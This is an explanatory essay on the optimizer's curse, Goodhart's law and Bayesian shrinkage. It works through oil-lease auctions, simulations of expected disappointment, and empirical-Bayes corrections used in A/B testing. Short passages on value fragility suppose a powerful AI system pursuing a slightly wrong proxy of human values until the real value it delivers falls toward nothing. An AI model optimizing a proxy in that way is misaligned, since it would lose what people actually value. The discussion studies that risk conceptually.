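# The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law: what Bayesian correction fixes and what it leaves

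## What do the optimizer's curse, Goodhart's law and value fragility each say?

The optimizer's curse is a result from decision analysis. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated worth should expect its true worth to fall short of that estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, is the looser claim that a measure that tracks a goal tends to track it less well once people optimize the measure. Value fragility is the claim, from the literature on artificial intelligence, that strongly optimizing a slightly wrong version of human values would lose most of what humans value. All three concern a gap between what someone measures and what they want, but they differ greatly in how much damage the gap does.

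### An executive with reason to doubt

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) opens with an executive whose analysts have evaluated several possible investments. They recommend the one with the highest expected net present value, meaning its forecast profits and losses converted into today's money. Their work looks careful and honest to her, but she has approved recommendations like this before, and those projects earned less than the analysts had forecast. Does she have grounds to doubt the new figure if she can't find a mistake in it?

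Many real executives share her doubt. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms, in which 80% of those who replied thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. About 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. In Smith and Winkler's account, the executive is right to expect less than the forecast even if the analysts are honest and competent.

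Some notation makes the reason easier to see. Let V stand for the true value of a project, by whatever standard the chooser cares about. Let U stand for the estimate and X for the error, so that

U = V + X.

If a project will earn $10 million and the analysts estimate $13 million, then V is 10, U is 13 and X is 3. (The original article instead uses μ for the true value and V for the estimate.) An estimate is *unbiased* when its error averages zero. If the analysts could assess the same project many times with fresh data, their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

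An unbiased estimate of $13 million doesn't imply that a project will earn $13 million on average. Unbiasedness concerns the average U of a project with a given V, but the executive needs to know the average V of a project with a given U, when that U has beaten all the others. A project usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the analysts happened to err in its favor. The errors average zero over all the projects but more than zero over those that come top. The average of U − V for the chosen project is the *expected disappointment*.

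To form a sensible expectation of V from U, the executive also needs to know roughly how good projects of this kind usually are. Rasmusen models a boss who sends staffers to measure the profitability of new policies. Before any report arrives, the boss already has a rough idea of how profitable such policies tend to be. This distribution of V is the *prior*. A staffer's report, U, is one noisy observation. Combining the two by the rules of probability gives the *posterior*, the distribution of V given U. Rasmusen assumes that values and errors both have symmetric distributions without multiple peaks, and proves that the posterior mean then falls between the prior mean and the report. If policies of some sort earn 90 on average and a staffer reports 120, the boss should expect more than 90 but less than 120.

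Statisticians call this pull toward the prior mean *shrinkage*. Smith and Winkler recommend it as the way to avoid the disappointment and describe it as "disciplined skepticism". Rasmusen adds that a boss can make the correction without understanding the statistics. A boss who discounts estimates because he believes staff get too fond of their own projects may have the wrong theory but still apply about the right discount.

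### From oil leases to project lists

The history begins with auctions for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry had done so poorly from these rights. As the economist Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*, the Gulf clearly held a lot of oil and gas, but excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheaper, it had paid off at "something less than the local credit union".

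In their explanation, several companies bid for the same tract, which is worth about the same to all of them, and each relies on an estimate from its own experts. Oil is hard to estimate from the surface, so some estimates are far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts overestimated. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, traces the phrase "winner's curse" to the engineers' article. *On Competitive Bidding* tested the engineers' hypothesis in a formal model, supported it, and established it much more generally.

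Records of actual lease sales suggest that companies bid too high, though studies disagree about whether they lost money. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value; 62% of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a different discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, and found that the companies had made money. But they also calculated what each of 18 regular bidders would have earned by scaling all its bids up or down. Twelve of them had bid too high, and the median firm would have earned the most by bidding 68% of what it actually bid.

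Thaler distinguishes a severe version of the curse, in which the winner loses money, from a milder one, in which the winner earns less than its experts forecast. The lease data fit the milder version better. Bazerman and Samuelson found the severe version in a classroom experiment, in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average.

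The optimizer's curse is mathematically similar to the oil auction, but the executive is one chooser with many options, whereas the auction has many bidders for one item. In the auction V is the same for every company, so their estimates differ only through their errors, and a company that learns it had the highest estimate has no reason to think better of the tract. The executive's projects also differ in V, so a high estimate is some evidence that a project's V is high.

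A bidder also has to think about rivals. Thaler explains that with more competitors, a company must bid higher to win, but winning is also a stronger sign that it overestimated the value of what it bought. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders typically made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction because they bid more aggressively when they should have bid more cautiously. The executive has no rivals to consider, so she only has to correct her own forecasts.

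In 1974 Brown applied the idea to firms choosing among capital projects. If a firm considers many projects and adopts a few, the net revenues of the adopted projects will tend to fall below the projections, even if the projections are unbiased for the complete set. Ten years later Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", in which decision makers systematically see worse outcomes than they expected, and showed that it arises in any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

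Smith and Winkler gave the effect its present name in 2006, in an article arguing that their own profession did not properly appreciate it. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he, Rogard and Lu independently published an overlapping analysis in 2007, which has since been cited three times. The 2007 paper considered a decision tree with a two-way choice in each of many situations. An analyst who always picks the branch with the higher estimate, and then averages the estimates of the picked branches, will overvalue the tree as a whole.

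According to Gelman, the curse is that the optimizer's forecasts are too optimistic, not that its decisions are bad. The executive may be right to approve the recommended project, as long as she doesn't base next year's budget on its estimate.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

Around 1970, the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart and a colleague examined whether the quantity of money could serve as a leading indicator of output and prices. Their first results suggested a fairly stable relation, but it did not last. In a 1975 paper on Britain's experience of monetary management, Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He seems a little rueful about the line's success. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he remarks that he is better known for this throwaway line in a speech than for hundreds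 of more serious articles.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the words Strathern used about examinations in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo use this wording to predict that scientists will game the metrics by which institutions evaluate them.

Strathern's popular version of Goodhart's law differs slightly from the original. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that fails when somebody tries to use it for control, but his sentence doesn't explain why. Strathern's wording suggests people responding to the target, such as teachers who teach to the test. Neither version indicates whether the measure becomes a slightly worse guide or a useless one.

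Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, dealt with this vagueness by splitting the law into mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, develop the scheme. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse, a proxy being the measure that stands in for the goal. They admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Garrabrant's own summary, in MIRI's *New paper*, uses V for the goal and U for the proxy, and illustrates each type with basketball:

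- In *regressional* Goodhart, anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for a high error, so the goal falls short of the proxy: height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is only 6'3".
- In *extremal* Goodhart, options with extreme proxy values lie where the relation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
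- In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as with someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents with goals of their own exploit the chooser's reliance on the proxy, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

The executive's situation is an example of regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant models it as U = V + X, where X is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the simplest and most fundamental Goodhart effect, because it affects every inexact metric.

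A scout who discounts the random seven-footer's height because height is a noisy guide to talent is doing what the executive should do with her forecast. Wadlow's case is different. His measured height of 8'11" was accurate, but the pituitary disorder that made him so tall also took him out of the range in which extra height goes with better play.

### Value fragility

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. He says human value has many dimensions, and that losing just one can ruin the future. For example, a civilization that kept every human value except boredom would spend eternity replaying one experience.

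In the notation above, V is now what humans really value, and U is the version of it that a powerful AI system pursues. The optimizer's curse implies only that the top-ranked option's V will be lower than its U on average. The outcome can still be excellent, just as the department in Thaler's example gets a better professor by interviewing more people. Value fragility is the much stronger claim that as the system searches harder for options with a high U, it ends up at options where V is close to nothing, even though U and V agreed well over the cases people had looked at.

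The executive can correct her forecast if she has a sound prior and knows roughly how noisy her analysts' estimates are. Would the same correction protect people from an optimizer that pursues a slightly wrong version of their values, or does it work only when the error is noise?

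## Why does the option with the highest estimate disappoint, and by how much?

Suppose the executive must choose between two projects, each of which will earn $10 million. Her analysts' estimate for each project is equally likely to be $3 million too high or $3 million too low. If the two errors are independent, four pairs of estimates are equally likely, in millions: 13 and 13, 13 and 7, 7 and 13, and 7 and 7. She picks the project with the higher estimate, which is $13 million in three of the four cases and $7 million in the other, for an average of $11.5 million. Since either project will earn $10 million, the one she picks will fall short of its estimate by an average of $1.5 million, even though both estimates are unbiased.

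The example, without the dollar figures, comes from Smith and Winkler's article, two pages of which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Each estimate is still right on average. If she breaks ties with a coin toss, the first project's estimate averages 11.5 when it wins and 8.5 when it loses, for an overall average of 10. But she builds only the winners, so she never finds out that the projects she turned down were better than their estimates.

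The bias comes entirely from using the same estimate to choose a project and to forecast its earnings. If a second team independently estimated the winning project's earnings, its estimate would average 10. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's result, proves this for any number of options.

### The proof

Suppose any number of options have fixed true values, and only their estimates vary from one occasion to the next. The "best" option is the one with the highest true value, and the "chosen" option, which may be different, is the one with the highest estimate.

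1. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so on every occasion its estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The best option's estimate is unbiased and averages out to its true value. So the average of the highest estimate is at least the highest true value.
2. No option is worth more than the best one. So the highest true value is at least the average true value of the chosen option.

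In symbols, with E for the average over occasions:

E[U of chosen] ≥ V of best ≥ E[V of chosen].

The expected disappointment is the difference between the two ends of this chain, so it can't be negative. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the first inequality from Jensen's inequality. For a function that curves upward, such as the maximum, the average of its values is at least its value at the average inputs.

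The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or equally large, or to follow any particular distribution. It holds for any set of true values, and therefore for any mixture of them, such as all the decisions an executive makes in her career. It does require that the analysts aren't systematically pessimistic, because habitually underestimating every project could cancel the curse.

The expected disappointment is strictly positive exactly when some other option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than the best one. (If several options tie for best, any of them can count as the best one.) Normally distributed (bell-curve) errors have no upper limit, so if they are independent there is always such a chance. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, the disappointment is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option. This is nearly right, but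 it fails when options tie. The executive with two $10 million projects can't make a wrong choice, yet her expected result is still $1.5 million below her forecast.

The chain has two gaps. The first, between the highest estimate and the highest true value, makes the highest estimate a poor guide to how good the best available option is. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) notes that, in general, no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists, and shows that it is hard to choose even a good one without knowing something about the distributions. The second gap, between the best option's true value and the chosen option's, is the *regret*, which is what the chooser loses by picking the wrong option.

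### Three options worth nothing

The proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size. To show the size, Smith and Winkler begin with three options whose true values are all zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1.

Choosing the highest estimate here means choosing the largest of three random errors. If F(u) is the chance that one error falls below u, the chance that all three do is F(u)³. The mean of this distribution is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, and because the chosen option is worth zero, this is also the expected disappointment. The disappointment is proportional to the noise, so if the executive's analysts typically err by $2 million on three equally good projects, she should expect the one she chooses to fall about $1.7 million short of its forecast.

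This disappointment is only an average. One time in eight, all three errors are negative and the chosen option turns out better than estimated. With ten options, all the errors are negative about one time in a thousand.

The following table shows what happens as the list gets longer. Smith and Winkler give figures for up to ten options. The figure for 100 comes from Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the one for 1,000 from Grossmann's *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (2022), and those for more than 1,000 from DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov's *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (2014). All of these figures assume equally good options and independent normal errors.

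| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 |

The disappointment keeps growing as options are added, but very slowly. It is only 1.5 times as large with a million options as with a thousand. A long list also makes disappointment nearly certain. Grossmann calculates that the largest of 1,000 such errors falls between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above zero in 95% of cases.

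The growth is slow because large normal errors are extremely rare. The largest of n errors is roughly the level that a single error exceeds one time in n. According to DasGupta and colleagues, one normal error in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, one in 10,000 exceeds 3.72, and one in a million exceeds 4.75. Going from 100 options to 10,000 therefore raises this level by 1.39 standard deviations, but going from 10,000 to a million raises it by only 1.03. The chance of an error above t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Because t is squared, each additional standard deviation reduces that chance by a larger factor than the one before.

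Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This turns out to be a ceiling on the expected maximum, and *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017), a mathematical blog post, has a short proof. Let M be the largest of n standard normal errors, and take any positive number λ. Then e^(λM) is at most the sum of e^(λX) over all n errors. Each term in that sum averages e^(λ²/2), so e^(λM) averages at most n·e^(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality again gives

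E[M] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The proof does not require the errors to be independent, so this upper bound holds however they are related.

The formula is a rather poor approximation. For a million options it gives 5.26, when the true figure is 4.86. DasGupta and colleagues want people to stop using it unless n is "fantastically large". It does show roughly how the maximum grows with n, as long as the errors are normal; errors with heavier tails can make the maximum grow much faster.

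### When some options really are better

Smith and Winkler say that equally good options are, in a sense, the worst possible case, because even perfect estimates would show no difference between them. Usually some options are better than others, so the best one needs less luck to get the highest estimate.

To see how much this helps, they simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Unfortunately their simulation had a mistake in it, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer’s Curse"*, give new figures for the disappointment. The old ones are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes reproduce them. Here is a selection of both:

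| Gap Δ between neighboring true values | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is more serious than the printed figures imply. With the figures corrected, a gap of one standard deviation removes just over a third of the disappointment, rather than about three quarters. The disappointment becomes negligible only when the gap reaches about three standard deviations.

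Smith and Winkler don't explain the mistake. But the printed numbers closely match the first gap in the proof, between the highest estimate and the *best* option's true value, so the original program probably subtracted the wrong true value. At Δ = 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, and subtracting the best option's value of 1 gives the printed 0.22. But the chooser misses the best option 27% of the time, so the option she picks is worth only about 0.68 on average. Her disappointment therefore averages 0.54, which is the printed 0.22 plus her average regret of 0.32.

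The table also shows why better estimates help so much. How often she picks the best project depends only on the ratio of the gaps to the noise. If neighboring projects differ by $1 million and the errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the expected disappointment is $540,000. If the analysts halve their errors, each gap equals two standard deviations, and the expected disappointment is 0.21 × $500,000, or about $105,000. It falls to around a fifth because the errors are smaller and she also picks the wrong project less often.

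A longer list of options increases the expected disappointment mainly when many of the options are truly close to the best. A project six standard deviations worse than the leader will almost never get the highest estimate, so including it has almost no effect.

### Errors that all the options share

So far the errors have been independent, but in practice they often aren't. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for developing the same oil field. The analysts may use the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground for every strategy, and if that estimate is too high, every strategy looks too good.

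An error like this doesn't help any strategy beat the others. In the two-project example, suppose the analysts' errors always match, so they report either 13 and 13 or 7 and 7. The executive's winning estimate is then 13 half the time and 7 half the time, so it averages 10 and her expected disappointment is zero. If the errors were always opposite, one project would always get a 13, and the project she chose would fall short of its estimate by $3 million every time.

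In between, there is a simple formula for normal errors when every pair has the same correlation ρ, a number that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, uses the standard way of splitting such errors:

X_i = √ρ · Z₀ + √(1−ρ) · Z_i.

Here Z₀ is a random draw that all the options share, and Z_i is a separate draw for option i. Z₀ shifts all the estimates equally, so it can't affect which option wins, and it averages zero over many decisions. Only the separate draws contribute to the curse. For equally good options, the disappointment is therefore √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With three options, it falls from 0.85 with independent errors to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.27 at a correlation of 0.9.

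Shared errors don't make the forecast any more accurate, though. When the analysts' errors always match, the executive's forecast is still off by $3 million every time, but it is too low as often as it is too high.

### Disappointment is different from regret

Disappointment compares the forecast with the result. Regret compares the best available result with the result. The two are easy to mix up, and the terminology doesn't help: Ben-Haim uses "regret" and "disappointment" as two names for U − V. Berman and colleagues, who study how companies choose between versions of a product or web page after a randomized experiment, keep them apart and connect them with an identity. In the notation used here it reads

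U of chosen − V of chosen = (U of chosen − V of best) + (V of best − V of chosen).

The left-hand side is the disappointment, and the last bracket is the regret. In the simulation with Δ = 1, the identity is 0.54 = 0.22 + 0.32. The first step of the proof shows that the first bracket can't be negative on average, so with unbiased estimates the average regret can't exceed the average disappointment. It can be much smaller, as in the example with three worthless options, where the disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero because no option was better than the one chosen. Gelman's point that the curse is in the forecast rather than the decision applies fully to that case.

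As the gap Δ between options grows, the disappointment falls steadily, while the regret starts at zero, rises to about 0.33 when Δ is around 0.8, and then falls again. The regret is small at first because choosing the wrong option loses little when the options are nearly equal, and it falls later because mistakes are rare when the options are far apart.

A chooser can correct her forecasts without improving her choices. If the executive subtracts the right amount from every estimate, the same for each, her forecasts will be correct on average. But the ranking doesn't change, so she approves the same projects and loses just as much by choosing wrongly. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and also found that the best way to choose was not always the best way to forecast. Picking the treatment with the higher raw average kept regret lowest whenever the treatments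 differed at all, but the raw average was the best forecast of the winner's performance only when the difference was large. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and another to forecast, gave less biased forecasts.

The executive should therefore worry about disappointment when setting a budget and about regret when deciding whether to pay for better analysis. Taking the same amount off every estimate is reasonable when all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are much noisier than others, she should discount those more, and a different project may then have the highest estimate.

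## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct the estimate, and when does it change the choice?

The executive should discount a forecast more when her analysts' errors are usually large relative to the real differences between projects of that kind. Suppose such projects earn $8 million on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million, and the analysts forecast $13 million for a new one. If their errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, she should expect the project to earn $12.5 million. She should expect $10.5 million if the standard deviation of the errors is $3 million, and only $9 million if it is $6 million.

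### The formula

These figures assume that true values and errors both follow normal distributions. Let m be the mean of the prior and τ² its variance (the square of its standard deviation), and let σ² be the variance of the errors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value V, given the estimate U, is proportional to how common V is among such projects, times how likely the analysts are to report U for a project worth V:

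e^(−(V−m)²/2τ²) × e^(−(U−V)²/2σ²).

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents. The sum is quadratic in V, so the posterior is also a normal distribution. Its mean lies at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(V − m)/τ² = (U − V)/σ².

Solving for V gives

posterior mean = m + b(U − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor b is the share of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean that the executive should believe. In the example, the gap is $5 million. When the errors have the same standard deviation as the true values, $3 million, b is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5 and she should believe half of the gap. When the errors have a standard deviation of $6 million, b is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and she should believe a fifth of it.

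The value of b depends only on the ratio of σ to τ, so a forecast with large errors may need little discount if the projects differ by much more. Because the ratio is squared, once the errors dominate, making them ten times larger cuts b to about a hundredth of its previous value.

The posterior variance is bσ². With σ at $3 million, the posterior standard deviation is about $2.1 million, so her corrected forecast of $10.5 million could still easily be wrong by $2 million in either direction.

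### Why the disappointment disappears

If the executive's prior and error model are right and she chooses the project with the highest posterior mean, her expected disappointment is zero. To prove this, let W be the posterior mean of a project, given all her estimates.

1. Her choice depends only on the estimates, so for any particular set of estimates she always chooses the same project.
2. Over all the occasions on which she would see that set of estimates, the average true value of that project is W. This is simply what a posterior mean is.
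3. The average of W − V for the chosen project is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so it is zero overall.

The proof doesn't depend on her picking the highest W, so it would work just as well if she picked the lowest or the second highest. It doesn't require normal distributions either.

Choosing among the adjusted estimates does not bring the optimizer's curse back. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's remedy, raised the concern that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates, so the chooser may face the same problem again. But a posterior mean, unlike an unbiased estimate, is right on average given the set of estimates she has when she chooses. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning".

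Shrinkage also biases her against exceptional projects. Suppose σ is $3 million and a project will really earn $17 million. The analysts' estimates for it average $17 million, but her posterior means average only $12.5 million. She overestimates terrible projects, and the two errors cancel out only if great and terrible projects are as common as her prior implies. Shrinkage therefore corrects the curse only on average over projects that fit the prior, even though the curse arises with any set of true values.

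The proof also requires her to use all the information that affected the selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give two examples from A/B tests, randomized experiments in which companies compare versions of a product. If a company tests many different changes and launches those with good results, the shrunk estimates need no further adjustment for selection. But if it tests one change many times and an analyst keeps only the successful tests, shrinking those results is not enough, because the discarded tests were also evidence about that change.

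Mudd and colleagues also simulated a company that launches a change only if it does well on two metrics, such as clicks and revenue, but estimates the effect on revenue from the revenue data alone. When the two effects were closely correlated, ordinary shrinkage shrank the revenue estimates far too much, because it ignored the favorable evidence about revenue from passing the test on clicks.

### Equal noise: a better forecast of the same choice

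Suppose 100 options have true values and errors that are independent and normally distributed, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus the error, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

Here b is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the option with that estimate is worth half as much on average, about 1.77. A chooser who takes the estimate at face value will, on average, overestimate the option's value by about 1.77.

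Shrinkage halves all 100 estimates. The highest falls from 3.55 to 1.77 on average, which is the right forecast of that option's value. This doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the chooser picks the same option as before. The best of the 100 options is worth 2.51 on average, so she still loses about 0.7 by not knowing which it is. If her analysts halved their errors, she would recover some of that loss, because the option she picked would be worth 2.24 on average.

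If the errors are normal and equally noisy, the ranking stays the same under any prior, not just a normal one. Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, use the known result that when the estimate rises by a small amount, the posterior mean rises by that amount times the posterior variance of V divided by σ². Neither variance can be negative, so a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean. An executive whose forecasts are all equally noisy, and who has no other reason to favor one project over another, can therefore choose without the prior and needs it only for the budget.

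### Unequal noise: a different choice

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style page on AI alignment, gives an example in which some estimates are noisier than others. Five options are each worth $10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

Suppose first that the chooser picks the option with the highest estimate, without correcting for error. The highest of five standard normal draws averages 1.16, so the best estimate among the good options averages about $12.33. A bad option beats this if its error exceeds $32.33, or 0.32 standard deviations. Each bad option's error is below that about 63% of the time, and all five are below it about 0.627⁵ = 10% of the time. The chooser therefore picks a bad option about 90% of the time. Her winning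 estimate averages about $99, but the option she picks is worth about −$17 on average.

Now suppose she uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 for all ten options. The calculation goes as follows:

| | Good options | Bad options |
|---|---|---|
| True value | $10 | −$20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | $2 | $100 |
| b | 400/(400 + 4) = 0.99 | 400/(400 + 10,000) = 0.038 |
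| Average estimate after shrinkage | $9.90 | −$0.77 |
| Standard deviation after shrinkage | $1.98 | $3.85 |
| Best of the five after shrinkage, on average | $12.20 | $3.70 |

Shrinkage leaves the good options with 99% of their original estimates and the bad ones with a twenty-sixth. To beat $12.20 after shrinkage, a bad option would need an original estimate of about $317, which is 3.4 standard deviations above its true value. When we allow for variation in the best good estimate, the chooser picks one of the five bad options only about 0.3% of the time. The chooser's average result rises from −$17 to about $9.90.

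Her forecast is still slightly too high. Her winning posterior mean averages about $12.20, so she can expect a disappointment of about $2.30. The no-disappointment proof doesn't apply because her prior is wrong. The prior allows the five good options to differ from one another by $20 or so, when they are all worth exactly $10. As a result, she mistakes small lucky errors for real differences.

Her prior was good enough to fix the choice, but that depended on its width:

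| Standard deviation of the prior | Chance of picking a bad option |
|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 86% |
| No shrinkage | 90% |

Widening the prior from 20 to 30 makes the mistake about 60 times as common. Misjudging the noise has a similar effect. If she keeps the prior of 20 but thinks the bad options' errors have a standard deviation of $50 rather than $100, she picks one of them about 53% of the time. Arbital objects to the Bayesian remedy because it assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the variances. The remedy can help without them, since every prior in the table does better than no shrinkage, but a rough prior can leave most of the problem in place.

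Shrinkage can change the choice if the options differ in how noisy their estimates are or in how widely their true values vary, since either difference gives them different values of b. It can also change the choice if the options have different prior means. Suppose the executive compares a factory expansion with a forecast of $13 million and a new product with a forecast of $15 million, and b is 0.5 for both. If expansions earn $8 million on average and new products $2 million, the posterior means are $10.5 million and $8.5 million, and she should choose the expansion. The choice can also change if a higher estimate doesn't always mean a higher posterior mean, which can happen when the errors have heavy tails.

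### Getting a prior from data

If the executive has many comparable estimates and knows how noisy they are, she can work out m and τ² from the estimates themselves. A puzzle in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is a good test of this. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with the number of coins inside plus some noise. The first box is labeled 50, with practically no noise. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true number. Those boxes are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Should you take the box labeled 60?

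The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, which is the sum of τ² and σ². The noise is the difference between two dice, so σ² is 66.5, which leaves only 5 for τ², the real differences between the boxes. So b is about 5/71.5 = 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4. This makes the box marked 50 narrowly the better choice. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine boxes.

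This method, called *empirical Bayes*, estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known. *Hierarchical Bayes* instead gives m and τ² their own probability distributions, so the final forecast reflects uncertainty about the prior. *The optimizer's curse* reports that Gelman and his coauthors tried both hierarchical Bayes and the parametric bootstrap in their 2007 paper on decision trees. The bootstrap simulates data from a fitted model, measures how much choosing the option with the highest forecast inflates that forecast in the simulations, and subtracts that amount from the real forecast.

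The prior doesn't have to be a bell curve. Geneticists often test many variants and report those whose estimated effects pass a strict significance threshold, and these estimates tend to shrink in follow-up samples. To correct for this, Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, use a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts some probability on an effect of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. This allows for a significant result being pure chance.

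A/B tests are an almost ideal case for empirical Bayes, because companies run thousands of them and can calculate the noise in each from its sample size. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, set the prior mean at zero and estimate τ² from a curated collection of past experiments. They worry that a single τ² for every experiment will shrink the rare big success too much. So they replace τ² in the formula for b with

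(U² + τ²)/4,

which grows with the result itself. Suppose τ and σ are both 1. Ordinary shrinkage halves every result, so 1 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 5. Under Meta's method, 1 becomes 0.33, 2 becomes 1.11 and 10 becomes 9.6. It is harsher on small results but leaves very large ones almost alone.

To test it, they took 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples and used each method to predict the second result from the first. The average error (multiplied by 1,000) was 1.280 for the raw estimates. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this by 12%, to 1.121, and the new method reduced it by 21%, to 1.012. The repeat experiments were also noisy, so no method could have brought the error to zero.

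Meta's method uses each result twice, once as evidence and once to set its own prior, so the no-disappointment proof doesn't apply to it. In simulations with a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage did better. Meta's method helps when a few changes really do have huge effects. It would be a bad choice for a company whose huge results usually come from broken measurements, because it shrinks those results least.

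### The best correction depends on the aim

With only a few options, there is little data for estimating a prior. Berman and colleagues shrink each version's result toward the average of all the versions, and estimate τ² from how much the results differ. With two versions, there is only one difference to use. They warn that the estimate of τ² is then noisy, and that the method can underrate a version that really is far better than the rest.

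They compared this with other corrections in a simulation based on real experiments from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. In their model, 82% of the versions had no effect, each experiment had 5,700 visitors, and the number of versions ranged from two to ten. Different methods won for different purposes:

- For a forecast that is right on average, they recommend cross-fitting, although shrinkage became more competitive as the number of versions grew.
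- For a forecast with a small typical error (they average the squared errors), they recommend Bayesian shrinkage. It did best with few versions, and bootstrap corrections overtook it with more.
- For a confidence interval that contains the true value as often as it should, they recommend a method of their own that uses neither a prior nor resampling.
- For choosing the best version, they recommend the raw averages.

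The first and last recommendations conflict because cross-fitting bases each choice on only part of the data. Suppose the true gap between two versions equals one standard error of the gap measured with all the data. A company would then pick the worse version 16% of the time using all the data and 24% of the time using half. It can avoid the conflict by choosing with all the data and using cross-fitting only for its forecast.

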